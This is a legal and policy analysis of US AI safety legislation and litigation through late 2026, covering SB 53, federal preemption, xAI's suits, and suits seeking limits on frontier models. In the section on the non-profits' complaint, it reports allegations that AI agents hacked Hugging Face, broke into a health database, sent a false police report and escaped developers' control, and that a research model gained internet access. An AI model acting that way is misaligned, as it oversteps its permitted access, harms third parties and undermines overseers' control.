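That summer, Wiener removed from the bill a proposed state agency for frontier models and criminal penalties for lying to it. He also limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. For open-source developers, he specified that the shutdown duty covered only models still under their control, and that someone who spent less than $10 million adapting a model would not count as its developer. The legislature passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.

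Newsom objected in his veto message that the bill focused on the largest models, even though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting. CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) gives a similar summary, that the bill was too broad and not properly based on risk. Newsom did not raise the First Amendment, although critics had argued that the bill restricted speech.

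### From SB 1047 to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly opposed SB 1047, was one of the group's three leaders. Its final report, in June 2025, emphasised transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The next month Wiener expanded SB 53 to include transparency duties (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

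| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 | Main objection to the SB 1047 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban | Economic and constitutional |
| Care | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Large developers must follow their own published framework | Economic |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down models it controls | No rule | Economic |
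| Audits | Yearly, by an outside auditor | None | Economic |
| Cloud computing | Providers must identify customers buying enough power to train a covered model | No rule | Economic, with some privacy concerns |
| Published documents | Safety plan, with redactions | Framework, transparency reports and summaries of risk assessments, with redactions | Constitutional |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected | Little opposition |
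| Size of model | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | More than 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Ignores small but dangerous models |

SB 53 met most of the economic objections. Developers no longer risked a lawsuit for failing to take reasonable care, and the maximum penalty fell from a share of training costs to $1 million per violation. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weaker law to lobbying by the technology industry. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it.

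SB 53 did less to address Newsom's own stated objection. It still applies only to the largest models, and its revenue threshold concentrates the duties on fewer companies. He may have changed his mind after reading the experts' report, but it is more likely that the liability rules and the release ban mattered more to him than he indicated in his veto message.

Fear of a First Amendment suit does not seem to have driven Wiener's rewrite, because SB 53 requires more disclosure than SB 1047 did, including the risk assessment summaries that are now the part most vulnerable to a challenge. The Ninth Circuit had blocked the reporting rules in AB 587, California's social media law, in September 2024, weeks before the veto of SB 1047, and every later draft of an AI bill carried the same risk. Dropping the release ban did remove a possible prior restraint, but the companies also had economic reasons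 to want it gone.

Defenders of SB 53 can argue that the compromise achieved something, since the 2024 bill never became law and this one did. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says that much of the statute legally requires practices that major companies already claim to follow. The state can therefore punish a company for breaking its own promises, but a company that makes weak promises faces little risk of punishment.

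New York also changed its AI bill without a lawsuit, which weakens the case that xAI's suit was essential in Colorado. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, the Carnegie Endowment notes. Governor Hochul agreed to sign it only if legislators accepted amendments, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*, and the final text closely follows California's.

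### The federal government against state AI laws

Trump's December 2025 order told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws, and told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. The Justice Department issued a memo to staff, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), on January 9.

An executive order cannot override a state law. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that the Commerce Department must refer a law to the Task Force, the Justice Department must sue, and a court must grant an injunction. Commerce was due to publish its list of state laws by March 11, 2026, but had not done so by late April. A preemption claim also needs a federal statute or regulation that conflicts with the state law, and Congress has passed no general AI law.

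The Justice Department has so far helped xAI in two cases. It is unclear whether even the Colorado case counts as the Task Force's work, because the department's announcement did not mention the Task Force and officials did not answer when Axios asked. No suit in the Task Force's own name had been reported by early December 2026. The department created a second AI task force in November, but that one coordinates criminal and civil enforcement involving AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

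The Justice Department would find it hard to join a suit against SB 53, California's frontier AI law, the way it joined the Colorado case. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the federal government join an equal protection case as of right if the attorney general certifies that the case is important, and xAI had made an equal protection claim in Colorado. SB 53 does not regulate discrimination, so the government would probably need either a claim of its own or the court's permission to join a suit.

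The other case concerned a Minnesota ban on AI tools that make realistic nude images of people from ordinary photos, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on July 27, 2026, five days before the ban took effect, and the Justice Department backed the company, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026). On September 4 the judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after its passage to sue. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* notes that the judge did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win. xAI has appealed.

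xAI has now challenged AI laws in three states. California and Minnesota defended theirs, and xAI failed to get an injunction in either. It got relief only in Colorado, where the governor and the attorney general had been criticising the law for nearly two years. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a suit is most effective when the officials on the other side already want a change.

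Narrowing a state AI law may not end federal objections to it. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement on AI, and Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) warns companies that Colorado's rewrite has not ended the agency's objections.

### Preemption in Congress

Congress could override state AI laws, which the executive order cannot do. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing those laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. An attempt to add preemption to the annual defence bill also failed. EPIC reports that Polis had supported the ten-year ban, while Weiser was among the 40 attorneys general who opposed it. Both officials thought Colorado's own AI law was flawed, but they disagreed about whether states should be able to write such laws.

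The White House published a framework in March 2026 for a federal standard that would override state laws. Hayden (2026) notes in *Patchwork or Consensus* that the administration defends the framework by citing "woke" laws such as Colorado's AI law and New York's RAISE Act. That label fits the RAISE Act badly, because the act concerns catastrophic risk and has no rules on discrimination.

In June two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that offers federal rules in exchange for limits on state ones. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* says it would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". The ban would likely block SB 53. Whether safety groups should accept depends on how the federal duties compare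 with the state ones and on what happens after three years. If the federal duties lapsed with the ban, states would have given up three years of regulating model development and gained nothing permanent.

No lawsuit against SB 53 or the RAISE Act had been reported by early December 2026. The absence of lawsuits is weak evidence that the laws are constitutional, since companies may find compliance inexpensive or prefer to focus their efforts on Congress. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and after what happened in Minnesota, a company that wants an injunction has good reason to file before then.

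### Separating lawsuits from lobbying

The most direct evidence of the suit's effect in Colorado would be a line-by-line comparison of the March 17 draft with SB 26-189. If the draft had already dropped the duty of care, the suit did not remove it. If legislators deleted it after April 9, their emails and committee testimony might show whether they were worried about how a judge would rule or responding to employers. Weiser's legal advice would be the best evidence of how seriously the state took xAI's claims, but it is probably privileged.

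To compare Colorado and California with other states, researchers could record when each state narrowed or abandoned an AI bill, whether anyone had sued or threatened to, and how much companies spent on lobbying. The December 2025 order attacked laws on bias, so researchers could compare bias laws with other AI laws before and after it. If withdrawals rose after the order only among bias laws, that would point to the threat of litigation. If states narrowed or abandoned both kinds at the same rate before and after, lobbying would be the simpler explanation.

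xAI's next step in Colorado will also be informative. The company has to decide whether to seek an injunction against the new law once the attorney general's rules are final. If it drops the case, the rewrite probably gave it most of what it wanted. If it goes on to attack the remaining notices as compelled speech, it is probably after a precedent that it could use against disclosure laws elsewhere.

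## Lawsuits that ask courts to impose or protect AI safety limits

On November 12, 2026, four non-profits asked a California judge to stop five companies from building more capable AI models. Neither California nor Colorado has a law that can stop a company from doing this, and the non-profits are using a consumer protection law that does not mention AI. State attorneys general also want courts to limit OpenAI's next models, and families are suing the company for damages over deaths they blame on ChatGPT. Anthropic is in court to defend the limits it puts on the use of its own model.

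### A suit to stop frontier development

Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the child safety group Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division (formerly xAI) in San Francisco Superior Court, a state court. The plaintiffs' lawyers include Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, and Tyler Whitmer of LASST, the group that wrote a brief in July defending California's training data law.

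California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. "Unlawful" covers any practice that breaks another law, so a plaintiff can use the Unfair Competition Law to enforce a criminal statute or the old rules on public nuisance, which is harm to the health or comfort of a whole community. A judge can order a company to stop the practice or give money back, but cannot award damages.

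Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

1. recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems;
2. developing artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental tasks) or superintelligence;
3. deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
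4. deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
5. deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

The hacking claim has the firmest legal basis, because California already makes it a crime to enter someone else's computer knowingly and without permission. The companies can reply that nobody on their staff knew what the AI agents were doing. No statute forbids building a more capable model, so the plaintiffs need the judge to find the first two practices unfair or a nuisance.

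The non-profits want two court orders, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). One would bar the companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than their best systems on the day of filing. The other would stop them from letting AI systems independently conduct or direct research into more capable AI. The companies could go on selling the products they had in November.

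Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* starts with the July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It adds that AI agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

They then quote the companies' leaders. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2015 that "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world". Anthropic's Dario Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25%. In papers filed that week for a public share sale, Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe.

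These quotations vary a lot in value as evidence. Altman made that remark before co-founding OpenAI, so it proves little about the company's products. Anthropic's share filing is recent and official, but companies list risks broadly in such filings to protect themselves from shareholder suits. Plaintiffs can best use the warnings to show that the companies could foresee the harm.

Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds the evidence of safety problems persuasive but the case for a halt much weaker. He objects that the plaintiffs treat incomplete understanding of AI systems as proof that nobody can control them, although regulators allow aircraft and medicines whose behavior nobody can predict perfectly. This objection is stronger against the superintelligence claim than against the hacking claim, where the plaintiffs can point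 to systems that did get out of control.

Bot Mutiny found no ruling and no formal response from any defendant by November 13. Defendants in California have 30 days to answer after receiving the court papers, so the first responses were due in mid-December at the earliest.

### Standing, policy and the size of the order

Even before the non-profits sued, lawyers doubted that such a suit could succeed, as Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported in September. The companies have four main defences.

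The defendants can first argue that the plaintiffs have lost nothing. Anyone could once sue under the Unfair Competition Law on behalf of the public, but in 2004 voters limited private suits to people who had lost money or property because of the practice they were challenging. The non-profits answer that they had to divert resources from other planned work, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

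A federal judge would probably reject that answer, as the Supreme Court did in *Clapper* when the plaintiffs pointed to the cost of their own precautions. California's courts accept such spending more readily. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), a doctors' association had spent at least 200 hours of staff time responding to an insurer's policy on referrals, and the state's Supreme Court accepted that as lost money or property. The spending had to serve the group's existing mission and could not be for preparing the lawsuit.

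The Alliance for Secure AI may have trouble with this test because its purpose is to warn about AI, so it can hardly claim that AI diverted it from its work. The Irreplaceable Education Fund says it moved resources from other work to AI risks, and the case can go ahead if one plaintiff has standing. Moving the case to federal court would not help the companies much, because a federal judge who found no standing would have to send it back to San Francisco rather than dismiss it.

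Second, the companies argue that judges should not make AI policy. In 2001 a California appeals court refused to apply the Unfair Competition Law to a health insurer's payment arrangements, because doing so would have required it to decide economic questions that belonged to legislators and regulators. The state's Supreme Court has also held that judges may not use that law to forbid something the legislature has specifically permitted. The companies can point out that California left SB 1047's release ban out of SB 53.

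The plaintiffs can reply that SB 53 does not authorise anyone to build anything, and that a governor's veto does not make a practice lawful. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs also argue that no other industry may regulate itself while making products this dangerous. That is a fair criticism of current law. But aircraft and medicines have regulators because Congress created and staffed agencies, so the comparison is a better argument for a new law than for a judge's order.

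Third, the order would be very broad and hard for a judge to enforce. "More capable" has no agreed measure, and a new model might be better at mathematics and worse at hacking. The order would not bind Chinese developers or smaller American ones. The freeze would also date from November 12, 2026, so if a trial took place two years later, the judge would have to order the companies to withdraw every better model they had released since. As far as news reports show, the non-profits had not asked for a preliminary injunction to block those releases before trial.

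The plaintiffs answer objections to the order's breadth better than objections to its enforcement. They argue that competition pushes each company towards more capable AI. Unlike an order against one company, an order against all five would reduce that pressure.

The companies' fourth defence is free speech. The First Amendment applies even though no government is suing, because a court order is government action. Since 1994 the Supreme Court has applied a stricter test to injunctions that affect speech than to laws with the same effect. Even an injunction that doesn't target the content of speech may restrict no more speech than necessary. A freeze on all more capable models would stop new translation tools along with new hacking tools, so it would probably fail this test if the judge treated AI development as speech.

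The plaintiffs can answer that training and hacking are conduct, and cite the early ruling in *Garcia*, which declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

The non-profits are much more likely to win a narrow order than a halt. A judge could, for example, forbid the companies from testing hacking agents on machines connected to the internet. OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it already trains its most advanced models without live internet access, so such an order would mainly prevent the company from abandoning that practice.

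### State attorneys general

An attorney general can enforce a consumer law without having suffered a loss. Florida's James Uthmeier sued OpenAI and Altman on June 1, 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that they advertised ChatGPT as safe when it had encouraged suicide, helped mass shooters and addicted children. Uthmeier asked for damages, clearer warnings, limits on collecting data from children under 13, and penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. He based every claim on Florida law, which helped him when OpenAI tried to move the case to federal court. A federal judge sent it back to state court in September, according to Dickerson's *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (2026).

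On September 28 Uthmeier went further and asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). He argued that the company cannot regulate its own technology (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). The motion was still pending in mid-November.

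The June complaint gives him a strong basis for an order on children and advertising, because most of it concerns what the existing product did to its users. It gives him a weaker basis for an order about models that OpenAI has not built. He accused Altman of releasing ChatGPT despite believing that AI could cause human extinction, but only in passing.

After Florida filed its September motion, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had paused training its most capable models. OpenAI says the pause lasted from September 20 to October 1, starting eight days before the motion, and attributes it to a research model that had gained limited internet access. The motion therefore cannot have caused the pause, though Florida's June lawsuit may have made the company more cautious.

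Eight more states sued OpenAI in October. They want penalties and an order barring the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. No accepted test for such alignment exists, so a judge who granted the order would have to devise one or appoint someone who could.

Such appointments usually come from settlements. In 2022 the main American drug distributors settled the states' opioid claims by agreeing to pay billions of dollars and send their shipment data to an independent clearinghouse that looks for suspicious orders. A similar agreement with OpenAI could give outside experts access to its models before release. OpenAI has a reason to consider one, since it faces nine states and would want to avoid nine different sets of rules. But the opioid settlements followed hundreds of thousands of deaths, so the states had far more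 bargaining power than Florida has now.

Voluntary promises may also help the attorneys general. In September OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for companies to commission outside safety checks but sets no timeline or penalty. A company that advertised those checks and then skipped them could face a deception claim like the one Florida has made.

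### Families

OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits, according to Tech Policy Press. These plaintiffs have the clearest standing because a loved one has died or suffered serious harm.

Some of these lawsuits have probably changed products already. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in August 2025. The company announced parental controls a week later and introduced them that September. Character.AI, which Megan Garcia had sued over her son's death, ended open-ended chats for under-18s that November. No court had ordered either change, but federal regulators and California legislators were also pressing the companies, so the suits were not the only cause.

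Plaintiffs in three cases over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University blame ChatGPT for helping the gunman plan the attack. The cases will test how far liability extends. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss them, arguing that it is not liable when a criminal uses factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

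OpenAI can cite a 1991 case about an encyclopedia of mushrooms. Two readers relied on it, ate a poisonous species and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that product liability law covers the physical book but not the ideas in it. But the court also suggested that software might count as a product if it fails to do what its makers designed it to do, which gives the families an argument.

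Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that one of the widows argues the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI. Her most useful precedent is a 1997 Fourth Circuit ruling that let relatives of a contract killer's victims sue the publisher of *Hit Man*, the murder manual he had followed. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it meant to help criminals, and OpenAI would not concede that.

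Damages could push developers towards safer designs without any judge having to define a safe model, because each company would weigh the cost of a safeguard against the cost of further lawsuits. This works for harm that a company can survive and pay for, but works badly for a catastrophe that could exceed what all insurers together can cover. That possibility is the plaintiffs' best reason for asking for a halt in advance.

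| Suit | Position in late 2026 | What the plaintiffs could realistically win | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Citizen and others against five developers | Filed November 12; no ruling | A narrow order on testing or containment; internal documents | Standing, and no law against building a more capable model |
| Florida against OpenAI | Request for limits on new models pending | Penalties, warnings, protection for children | The claims mostly concern existing products |
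| Eight states against OpenAI | Filed in October | Penalties; a settlement with outside monitoring | No test for whether a model is aligned |
| Florida State University families against OpenAI | OpenAI has asked for dismissal | Damages; product changes | Whether a chatbot is a product, and the gunman's own responsibility |

### Documents

Any of these plaintiffs could obtain valuable evidence without winning the case, because both sides have to hand over relevant documents once a suit gets past the first motions. Uthmeier already quotes evidence from another lawsuit, the private diary of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, which became public during Elon Musk's suit against the company. In one entry, Brockman considered switching to a for-profit structure and wrote that "making the money for us sounds great and all".

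If the non-profits' suit survives the first motions, their lawyers can ask all five companies for internal risk assessments, including the parts that SB 53 lets the companies remove from the published versions. Courts usually limit access to trade secrets, so the public might see little of this material before a trial. A settlement before trial could keep the documents secret permanently, so a group that wants publicity has reason to be wary of settling.

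Some groups sue only for documents. In September 2026 the non-profit Protect Democracy sued federal agencies for records connected with an executive order on advanced AI. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) points out that the order applies to "covered frontier models" but does not define them. A court can order an agency to release records without deciding anything about AI policy, so these suits avoid most of the obstacles faced by suits that request a halt.

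### A suit against slowing down

Another lawsuit, from September 2026, accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. It presents the companies' paying subscribers as the victims, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

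Good intentions are a weak defence to an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to let the National Society of Professional Engineers justify a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous engineering. AI companies accused of agreeing to slow down would do better to deny that they agreed on anything. Some of their chief executives have publicly supported slowing down, but since 2007 plaintiffs have needed more than similar behaviour to get such a case past the first stage. Companies may also jointly ask the government for rules that would slow them all down.

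The antitrust claim complicates any settlement with Public Citizen. If the five companies promised the non-profits that none of them would build a more capable model, they would be competitors agreeing to hold back a product. A halt that a judge imposed after a trial would carry much less antitrust risk, because the companies would be obeying an order they had opposed. A halt required by law would also carry much less risk, so a company that sincerely wants everyone to slow down has a reason to lobby for one.

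### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude, its AI model, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence work. Congress created the label mainly for suppliers that an enemy could use to spy on or sabotage government systems.

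Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California held that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the other 2–1. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

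Civil liberties groups supported the company. EFF, FIRE and the Cato Institute joined one brief, and the ACLU and the Center for Democracy & Technology filed another. These groups have disagreed about other technology cases, but rarely about retaliation for criticising the government. The government's strongest reply is that it may choose its suppliers, and that military commanders do not want a vendor's policy to limit what a weapon can do. That would justify buying from another company, but it is a much weaker justification for labelling this one a danger to the country.

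The appeals court's reasoning could conflict with AI safety laws. Legislators who favor a kill switch want developers to keep control over their models after selling access to them. If that control makes a supplier a security risk, developers that want military contracts have a reason to give up the control. Congress could remove the conflict by specifying which controls a government supplier must keep.

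The case also concerns a different kind of limit from the one Public Citizen wants. If Anthropic wins, companies will be freer to refuse dangerous uses of their models but will not be required to. Anthropic could also cite a broad ruling on its speech rights when it defends itself against the non-profits in San Francisco.

### Rulings that would make courts into regulators

Florida's motion may produce the first clear answer on whether courts will impose AI safety limits. To grant the part about new models, the judge would have to decide who checks them and what tests they must pass. Appointing an outside expert with power to examine models before release would in effect make the court a safety regulator. An order that only barred OpenAI from making claims it cannot support would be ordinary consumer protection.

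In the San Francisco case, the companies will probably first ask the judge to dismiss the suit. If the judge accepts the non-profits' standing and declines to leave the question to the legislature, other groups will copy the complaint, and the companies will have to hand over documents whatever happens at trial. A dismissal for lack of standing would not stop California's attorney general, who does not need to have lost money to sue under the same law. If the state declined to take over the hacking claim, which is the strongest, that would suggest that officials prefer to rely on SB 53.

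The Florida State University cases could affect when AI developers owe damages. If the federal court rules that ChatGPT is a product, other developers could face juries over how they designed their own systems, and insurers could start asking about a company's safeguards before covering it. Researchers could then check whether safety testing changed more at the companies that had been sued than at the others, but they would need to start collecting data on testing now, before the first verdicts.
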